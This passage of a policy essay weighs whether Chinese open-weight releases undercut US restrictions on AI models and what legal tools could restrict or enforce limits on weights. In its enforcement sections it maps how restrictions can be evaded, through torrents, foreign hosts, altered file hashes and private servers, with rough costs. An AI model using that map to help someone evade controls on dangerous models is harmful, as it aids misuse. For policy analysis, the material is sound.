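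K3's release is not evidence that these policies had already helped China. The controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks and ended 16 days before K3's launch, so Moonshot had almost certainly done most of the work on K3 before they began. Sacks was warning about the future, and evidence for his warning would be American companies delaying releases or losing customers because of a rule. Some customers have left. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, but Lindy did so to cut costs.

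### The same releases as grounds for action

Others have used the same releases to argue for new controls or for keeping existing ones. After R1, CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* argued that the government had to rethink its export controls. *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (Ball, 2025) argued that they still mattered. DeepSeek had bought Nvidia chips designed to fall just outside the 2022 rules, and the government did not close that gap until 2023. Ball also thought that controls were never likely to stop one company from reaching a particular benchmark, and that their purpose was to limit how widely China could run AI.

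Congress responded to DeepSeek's rise by barring the company's models from the Pentagon in December 2025. Moonshot's K3 then prompted at least four proposals. Sacks wanted fewer controls, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory testing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation and of obtaining restricted chips, and other officials discussed sanctions.

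Each of these people also relied on a judgement that K3's benchmark scores cannot settle, such as how dangerous the next model will be or whether Moonshot could have built K3 without American chips. Ball stated one such judgement openly when he opposed restricting open weights in January 2025. He argued partly that neither o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, nor R1 could carry out a large cyberattack on its own, and added that this might change. The restrictions he opposed included the ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill that would have let the Commerce Department ban the release of frontier open-weight models and nearly became part of the annual defence bill.

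### Four premises

A foreign release makes a domestic restriction pointless only if the foreign model is as capable as the one the rule would stop and arrives soon. Its developer must also be able to build it without technology that the domestic government controls, and must keep publishing model weights.

Whether the foreign model is as capable depends on the task. The table gives percentage scores from two more of the tests that Amazon reported with Ergo's release. AutomationBench-AA measures how well AI agents carry out work tasks, and Terminal-Bench Science measures scientific work on a computer.

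| Model | AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China, open) | 73.3 | 35.7 |
| Ergo (US, open) | 70.0 | 21.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 (France, open) | 57.8 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (US, closed) | 69.5 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (US, closed) | 68.5 | 67.9 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good substitute for Ergo on both tests. It is also a good substitute for the closed models on AutomationBench-AA, but it completes only about half as many scientific tasks as they do. The argument that a foreign substitute is available can therefore work against a restriction on Ergo but fail against one on GPT-6 Astra. K3 had a similar weakness in July, when it topped the web development leaderboard but completed none of the browser attacks that the British and American institutes set it.

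A substitute also has to be affordable, and cost would not have stopped people from switching to K3. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $0.94 per task, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 and about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8.

Foreign equivalents arrive soon by most standards. On Raschka's index, R1 and K3 were both less than five months behind the closed frontier at release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. But a few months can be long enough for a software company to fix a flaw, so a domestic rule can still be useful even if it only delays access to a capability for that long.

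The most doubtful premise is that foreign developers don't depend on American technology. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips, and Ball thought it had probably used OpenAI's outputs too, because its V3 model's outputs often named OpenAI as its maker. How much K3 depended on American chips and models is still disputed. If a foreign developer needs American inputs, the United States can slow its releases by restricting those inputs, so it can't treat the release dates as fixed. A rule against publishing American weights would do little to stop foreign developers from training on American models' outputs, since they mostly get those outputs through paid access to closed models.

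Developers also change their minds about publishing. In January 2025, Meta was the only American company Ball could name that published frontier models. The timeline of key open-weight models in Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists nothing from Meta after July 2024. Chinese licences have become stricter too. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence but required the largest companies to pass a security review before hosting GLM-5.3. Moonshot and MiniMax ask large hosts for a separate agreement. These terms don't stop anyone from downloading a model, but they show that the companies don't regard unconditional release as permanent. Beijing's draft export catalogue would also let officials stop releases that they now intend to license automatically.

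The US government can influence whether this last premise holds. The Z.ai engineer who said that publishing large models changed little for China's security based this partly on the United States already having stronger ones. If officials in both countries reason this way, each side will cite the other's releases as a reason not to act, and neither government will restrict anything, even at a level of capability that both consider dangerous.

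### What a domestic rule would delay

On December 3, 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, 177 days behind. For simplicity, we round these lags to three and six months and assume that they stay the same.

Suppose a closed model reaches a new level of capability on January 1, 2027. Moonshot publishes a model at that level on April 1, and Amazon would publish one on July 1. A US rule that stops Amazon wouldn't remove any capability from the world, because people could still download Moonshot's model, which would have been available for three months. Something close to this happened with Ergo. When Amazon published it, the weights of K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on Raschka's index, had been available for 27 days.

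Now suppose that China stops releases at the new level before April. People would still have K3.1 Pro, because nobody can recall it, but Amazon's July model would be the first open one at the new level. If the rule blocked that release, no open model would reach the new level until another developer caught up. If that developer were a European company, assumed here to be nine months behind the frontier, its model would arrive on October 1, and the rule would have delayed open availability by three months.

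The result also differs if an American laboratory publishes at the frontier. If OpenAI released the weights of its best model on January 1, anyone could download that capability three months before Moonshot matched it. A rule that stopped OpenAI would delay public access to that capability by about three months, even if Chinese laboratories kept publishing as before.

In general, if the domestic developer's lag is d, and the shortest lag of any publisher that the rule does not reach is f:

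delay = max(0, f − d)

| Situation | Domestic lag (d) | Shortest other lag (f) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| China keeps publishing, US developer is six months behind | 6 months | 3 months | none |
| China stops, US developer is six months behind | 6 months | 9 months (assumed) | 3 months |
| China keeps publishing, US developer publishes at the frontier | 0 | 3 months | 3 months |
| China stops, US developer publishes at the frontier | 0 | 9 months (assumed) | 9 months |

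The three-month figure for a frontier release may be too low, because measuring the lag back from an open model's release understates how long people wait for a given capability in an open model. If Anthropic had planned to publish Claude Fable 5's weights at launch, blocking the release might have delayed open access to that level of capability by almost five months, until K3.1 Pro passed it.

The calculation also assumes that the American release would not help the foreign developer. If OpenAI published its best model, Moonshot could train it further instead of building an equivalent, and might release its own next model sooner. Stopping the release would then delay later Chinese models as well.

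A single index hides some differences between models. Ergo scores below K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index, but above it on Amazon's private coding test. Stopping Ergo's release could therefore have kept a little coding ability out of circulation. A regulator would need to compare the two models on the skill it was worried about, such as building working attacks.

Three months is enough time to test a model and warn the companies whose software it can break into, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine. Once Moonshot has published an equally dangerous model, a restriction on an American one is no longer worth keeping, because it only deprives people of an alternative. A sensible rule would therefore let a restriction lapse once testers had confirmed that an equivalent was freely available. If the government applied such a rule to every new generation, the best open models would stay about three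 months behind the frontier even if American laboratories wanted to publish immediately.

In the first situation, a domestic rule has no benefit but still has drawbacks. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. The article argues that ending American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would move more of the world's developers to Chinese models. That seems right as long as China keeps publishing better open models than American companies do. This argument is a strong objection to banning a model like Ergo, but a weaker one to requiring a test that delays its release by a few weeks.

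### What a foreign release can show

K3.1 Pro's release made its level of capability available to anyone with enough hardware. Regulators should take that into account before they restrict an American model at or below that level. But the release does not show that this level is safe. Moonshot might have made a mistake, and the harm might take months to appear or be hard to trace.

A foreign release also does not show that more capable models are safe to publish. About three months after K3, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. Anyone who took K3's weaker results as evidence that open models could do little serious hacking would have been wrong by early November. On Raschka's index, the best closed model scores 368 and K3.1 Pro scores 337, so closed developers already have capabilities that no open release provides.

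Most of the approval rules that Sacks criticised would apply in that range. A government that tests a closed model before release can require better safeguards, and the developer can apply them to every customer. Those safeguards are still useful after K3.1 Pro's release, because K3.1 Pro cannot do everything the closed model can. The test also gives the government a few months' warning of what people will soon be able to download. Early testing becomes more important if foreign developers catch up faster.

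Rules on deployment and liability depend even less on who publishes weights. Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent that sends patients' records to a stranger. A law that holds the vendor liable for failing to test the agent can apply whether the vendor built it on Kimi, Ergo or a closed model. Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi's weights does not change the harm to the patients or the vendor's ability to prevent it. A rule could also require American hosts to block customers who try to break into computer systems. Some attackers would run the model themselves, but others lack the hardware or skill.

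This distinction also matters for SB 1047, whose testing duties would have applied to closed models as well as open ones. Even if Qwen 2 was a reason to let Meta publish a weaker model, it gave OpenAI no reason to skip testing a stronger one.

### What American weights do for rivals and allies

In the *Geopolitical Considerations* chapter of its 2024 report on open weights, the US agency NTIA examined how American releases might help rival countries. It warned that they could save those countries the cost of training their own models, help their armed forces, and undercut controls on chips, since a country that downloads a strong model needs fewer chips to get one. It cited a comment from CNAS that leading Chinese laboratories had applied the design and training process of Meta's Llama models to their own.

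The NTIA also saw benefits in open American weights, which could lead developing countries to use fewer models from US rivals, strengthen ties with allies that wanted an open ecosystem, and discourage other countries from building competing models. It described the added military risk as unknown and did not conclude whether the benefits or the risks were greater.

The chapter assumed an American lead. In 2024, according to the NTIA, many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. By December 2026 the best open model was Chinese, and the American company Thinking Machines had trained one of its models partly on Kimi's outputs. Publishing Ergo gives Moonshot little it doesn't already have, so the NTIA's main worry is now weaker for models at that level. That worry would still apply if an American company published a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

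A policymaker can argue that an American release would give China a capability it lacks, or that China will soon publish an equivalent model anyway. The first argument weakens the second, because the more a Chinese developer such as Moonshot needs the American weights, the less anyone can count on it to supply a substitute. Supporters and opponents of restrictions both need to say how capable a model they mean.

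The NTIA also warned that a country that bans open weights when others do not would have to keep its citizens from downloading models hosted abroad, which could split the internet into separate zones. A rule that only stops American developers from publishing weights avoids this, but it leaves foreign models available to everyone in the United States.

### Why European releases figure so little

People who argue that foreign models can substitute for American ones almost always mean Chinese models, although French open-weight models have been available since 2023. One reason is that, for most of the debate, no European release was capable enough to substitute for the best American models. Lambert's timeline includes Mistral 7B and Mixtral, both from late 2023, but no later European model up to the date of the lecture, October 22, 2026.

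Mistral Large 4 has narrowed the gap but not closed it. Mistral presents it as the best open-weight model for coding, but Amazon's tests do not support that claim. The model trails Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo and GLM-5.3 on both of the coding tests discussed earlier, and it completed only 3.1% of the scientific tasks. Amazon has an interest in these results because it sells a competing model, but the differences are large.

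The other reason is political. Sacks's argument is about losing a race to a rival, and few people in Washington think of France as one. Even in Europe, companies and journalists tend to compare Mistral with China. After R1's release, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called DeepSeek "China's Mistral", according to CSIS's *DeepSeek*. Mistral also claimed R1 proved that smaller models needing far less computing power were viable. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents the new model as Europe's answer to Chinese open weights.

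The basic argument applies to European and Chinese releases alike, because an attacker can use a capable model from any country. If Mistral published a model as good as Ergo, stopping Ergo would not deprive attackers of any capability, even if China had closed all its models. At present, Mistral's Large 4 is too weak to substitute for Ergo. It matters mainly because it sets the minimum capability that would remain available if Chinese and American developers both stopped publishing models.

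However, Mistral's releases are easier for the United States to influence. Mistral trained Large 4 on Nvidia processors, so it depends openly on American hardware. It is subject to the EU's AI Act and, as Franzen reported, planned to let government authorities test the model before it published the weights. Sacks's claim that the rest of the world will not follow American rules therefore applies poorly to Mistral. European governments are also more likely than China's to agree on common tests with the United States.

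An agreement with Europe would have little effect while Moonshot kept releasing models, because those releases would still determine when each capability became freely available. The agreement would matter a great deal if Chinese developers stopped publishing models. In the table's second situation, a European release ends the delay after three months. If Europe applied the same restriction as the United States, the delay would last until a developer elsewhere caught up.

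## What can lawfully be restricted and enforced

The US government can do little about a model file that is already public, but it has considerable power over the American companies that host the model, build products on it or sell to federal agencies. It could also try to stop an American developer from publishing a model, but that would raise the question of whether model weights are speech, which courts have not settled.

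In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Khawam points out that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, so one way to find out may be to follow a model file from its developer to its users.

### From upload to private server

| Point | Who could receive an order | What the order could require | What would still get through |
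|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | The developer, from its own government | Test the model, or delay or withhold the weights | Models from other countries |
| Download sites and mirrors | Hugging Face and other American sites | Remove the file and known derivatives | Copies on foreign sites or shared directly between users |
| Cloud host | American companies that sell access | Drop the model, or check customers and log requests | Access through foreign hosts |
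| Application | Companies such as Airbnb and Cursor | Disclose or replace the model | Undisclosed models, and attackers' own tools |
| Private server | Whoever holds the file | Delete it | Almost everything, since officials rarely know who has a copy |

An order before upload works best because the developer still has the only copy. Washington could issue such an order to Amazon, but only Beijing has that direct power over Moonshot. The order could ban release, but NTIA's *Policy Approaches* also lists staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually while studying the risks, and government approval of a model's licence.

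Once the file is out, other sites can host copies. Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey a valid order, but Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, in China. Users can also share files directly through a torrent, with no central site to receive an order. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama weights this way, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating.

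People can download and store Kimi K3 despite its size. Its 1.56 terabytes fit on an ordinary hard drive, and downloading them takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. Sites can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, but fine-tuning or compressing the model changes the hash.

Cloud hosts are easier to regulate. K3 needs so many chips that most people use it through a host, and a company selling access to the public cannot easily hide. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that such companies may offer contractual protections and established security controls, which a customer running the weights alone would have to arrange. But hosts don't necessarily check the models. According to Just Security, Microsoft's documentation says models the company does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not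 been evaluated by Microsoft".

A company that rents out bare machines knows even less, because it may see only a customer's bill and power use. It could check who the customer is, but it would have to inspect private workloads to find out whether the customer was running K3.

The Treasury Department and the White House science office have discussed a disclosure rule, according to The Jerusalem Post. At the application stage, honest companies would comply with it, but officials would need some way to check the others, as the Cursor case showed.

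### Does Washington lack a legal tool?

Cheung and Wang's claim that Washington "currently has no legal tool for controlling model weights" is nearly right for export licences, but too broad for the government's powers as a whole.

American export rules generally do not cover published technology. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that technology counts as published when people can get it without restrictions on passing it on. WilmerHale adds that a model's status can depend on its licence. K3's licence lets anyone copy its weights and restricts only some commercial uses, so K3 probably counts as published. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, since repealed, exempted published weights.

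The Commerce Department could try to narrow the exclusion, as it has done for some published encryption software. That would have little effect on K3, because someone in Brazil can download the file from China without anything leaving the United States. According to an article in Just Security, export controls on open-source models would likely be porous and reduce American influence.

Export rules could matter more for an American model that is not yet published. The department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June by sending Anthropic a letter, and it could send Amazon a similar one about Ergo's successor. The legal basis would be uncertain. Amazon could argue that posting the weights publishes them, which takes them outside the rules, while the department could argue that Amazon needed a licence before posting them.

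The June letter led to a lawsuit in which an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada argued that the directive exceeded the government's statutory authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department has since lifted the controls, which may leave the court with little to decide.

The Entity List does even less to stop downloads, because it restricts what Americans send to a listed company. An American can download GLM-5.3 even though Z.ai is on the list. Sending Z.ai unpublished technology, such as a private improvement to the model, could require a licence.

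#### Rules on foreign technology

The most useful existing power seems to be the Commerce Department's programme on information and communications technology and services (ICTS), which lets the department prohibit transactions involving technology from foreign adversaries. Just Security argues that the department could use it to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs, and describes two precedents.

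The 2024 Kaspersky ban named one company. A similar order could name Moonshot, but officials would have to tie the risk to that company and issue a new order for each new developer. The January 2025 rule on connected vehicles instead defined a category of technology and prohibited it when the supplier was subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Regulators writing a similar rule for AI could use test results to decide which models and uses to cover.

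Neither precedent closely matches open weights. The Kaspersky order did not punish people who kept using the antivirus software, but it stopped Kaspersky from updating it, so existing copies soon became less useful. K3 works just as well without updates. An ICTS order could therefore remove K3 from American clouds, but private copies would remain just as capable.

The ICTS programme is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which is also the legal basis for most sanctions. IEEPA does not let the president regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. In September 2020 a federal judge relied partly on this exception to block the first Trump administration's ban on new TikTok downloads.

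Weights might fall under the exception because they are data that anyone can copy and study. The government would argue that they work mainly as software. It would have a better chance of defending an order on paid hosting than one on downloads, because the host is selling a service.

Sanctions on Moonshot could also affect large hosts by making illegal the separate agreement that K3's licence requires them to sign with the company. Someone using a free copy would have no such agreement. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Treasury could not sanction some of the software behind Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, because nobody could own or control it. That ruling only partly helps K3's users, because Moonshot at least keeps legal rights in the model through its licence.

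The Supreme Court limited IEEPA in February 2026, when it struck down President Trump's tariffs. According to the court archive Oyez, the Act lists nine actions a president may take, which include prohibiting transactions but not imposing tariffs. A ban on dealings with Moonshot would therefore have a firmer legal basis than the tariffs had. But Del Terzo (2026) writes in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* that the decision may reshape executive power well beyond trade. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left only a narrow path for regulating open-weight models.

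#### Procurement and new legislation

The government has much more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. It can require contractors to meet a standard that it could not impose on every business. Just Security gives the example of a NIST publication on protecting sensitive information, which began as guidance and became a condition of defence contracts. Standards for testing models could become contract conditions in the same way.

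Congress could also pass a new law. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred American companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok unless it separated from Chinese control, as the law firm Dorsey explains. The law applied to app stores and hosting companies, not users, so Congress could use it as a model for rules on model download sites and cloud providers.

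But the Court relied on TikTok's collection of Americans' data, and K3 running on an American server need not send any data to China. A law restricting K3 would need a different justification, such as the risk of sabotage, for which no public test has yet found evidence.

The EU has clearer legal powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But a recall would not remove private copies, and collecting a fine from a Chinese company with few European assets could be difficult.

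### Are weights speech?

If courts treat publishing weights as protected speech, the government will have to justify any restriction under the First Amendment. Opponents of restrictions often rely on court cases about encryption code, which Rozenshtein (2024) reviews in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. Export rules required him to get permission, which the State Department refused. A district court ruled for Bernstein, and an appeals panel upheld the ruling 2–1, reasoning that source code can be speech because cryptographers use it to express ideas to each other. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. The panel's opinion, the best-known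 ruling that "code is speech", therefore has no legal force, although other courts have followed its reasoning.

Two later decisions do have legal force. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. The program remained easy to find online, so the order did little to stop people from using it.

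Rozenshtein thinks weights are much less expressive than source code. A programmer can read a short program, but even an expert cannot tell what billions of numbers mean by reading them. People use weights mainly to make a computer do something. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, add that no human writes the weights and that a model's outputs often express views that neither its developer nor its user holds.

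Other lawyers disagree. An article in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. On that view, a restriction would face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and usually the least restrictive means. But *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* found that almost every justice in the NetChoice cases on social media expressed doubt that using AI tools was protected speech in that context.

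Rozenshtein's argument about the weights is convincing, but it does not settle the rights of users. He accepts that people may have a right to use a model, just as they have a right to play a video game whose code they cannot read. In 2024 he thought that, for most people, this right did not extend to the weights, because they could use a model through the cloud. That reasoning is weaker for someone who needs to work offline, or who lost access to Fable 5 when the government intervened.

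If courts applied intermediate scrutiny, the government would need an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech, and could not restrict speech much more than that purpose required. Salib and colleagues think a rule against releasing models that could help cause mass casualties would pass. They say regulation might fail if the regulator rejected safety certifications without reading them or deliberately set an impossible standard.

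A ban on Chinese models because they repeat Communist Party narratives would be harder to defend in court, because it would single out models for their political content. Courts are very suspicious of such restrictions. Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, probably has no First Amendment rights, but American hosts and users do. CAISI's measurements of political bias may help buyers choose a model, but officials who cited them to defend a ban could weaken their case.

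### Licensing with a deadline

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible because a rule without them could stand for years before a court struck it down, and developers would have no reliable way to challenge a license refusal in the meantime.

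The Supreme Court set out the basic procedural protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Under the ruling, a censor had to either allow the film or go to court within a short fixed time. The court had to rule promptly, and the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected.

For a model, that could work as follows:

1. Congress defines the dangerous capabilities that can justify a refusal, such as substantial help for a novice making a biological weapon.
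2. The developer submits the weights, and testers have 30 days.
3. If they find no such capability, the developer may publish.
4. If they do, the agency must ask a judge for an order against publication and present its evidence, in private where necessary.
5. The judge rules by a fixed date, and any order expires unless the agency renews it.

These steps would protect developers from an agency that never answers. They also create a safety problem, because if the agency missed a deadline, a dangerous model could be permanently released. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the agency ask the judge for one short extension, as long as it explained what it still had to test.

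In the dispute over Fable 5, a deadline and a hearing would have forced the government to give the detailed reasons that Anthropic said were missing. They might also have shown that those reasons were good.

### Possession, hosting and procurement

A ban on possessing a model would apply to everyone in the United States who has a copy. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 that came close to such a ban, since it would have prohibited importing AI technology developed in China. The table compares a possession ban with limits on commercial hosting and a federal procurement ban.

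| Measure | Whom it binds | Cost to lawful users | Effect on a determined attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on possession | Anyone with a copy | Very high; companies and researchers must delete models and products built on them | Small; the attacker keeps or downloads a copy |
| Limits on commercial hosting | American companies selling access | Low to moderate for customer checks, high for a ban | Moderate at most; the attacker needs a foreign host or private hardware |
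| Federal procurement ban | Agencies and their contractors | Low for most people, higher for contractors | None outside government systems |

A possession ban is the most burdensome restriction and the hardest to enforce. Officials would need a reason to search a private computer, and they would have to determine whether an altered model came from K3. An additional charge for keeping the file would do little to deter someone already planning to break into a bank. The ban might deter amateurs, but it would also stop the security researchers who study what K3 can do.

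Hosting limits are better targeted, at least against people without much money. UK AISI's successful simulated attacks with K3.1 Pro cost about $42 each. If accelerators rented for $3 an hour each, running K3 privately on 64 of them would cost roughly $190 an hour, or about $140,000 a month. That would discourage many small criminals, though not a government or a successful ransomware gang. A foreign host with no such limits would make the rule much cheaper to get around.

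The limits could be customer checks, logging and blocks on obvious attacks, applied to any sufficiently capable model. Most customers could then keep using K3 at a somewhat higher price and with less privacy. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but argues that the companies providing access are often best placed to act against misuse. A complete ban on hosting would do little more to stop attackers who can go abroad, and would burden lawful users far more.

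A federal procurement ban is meant to keep a model that officials distrust out of government systems. According to Zhou, the proposed China FIREWALL Act would give the White House budget office 60 days to write the rules and would require agencies to remove covered models already in use. It includes exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Zhou expects procurement rules to discourage some contractors from using Chinese models in their work outside federal contracts.

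Of the three, hosting limits seem the most promising response to criminal misuse, and a procurement ban seems the easiest to defend for sensitive government work. Neither would stop someone with a private copy of a model from using it to make a biological weapon. *Responsibility follows control* would let the government block a release only when product safeguards and rules on product use could not prevent a serious danger in time. A model that gives substantial help with biological weapons could meet that test, but the order would have to reach the developer before the model is uploaded.
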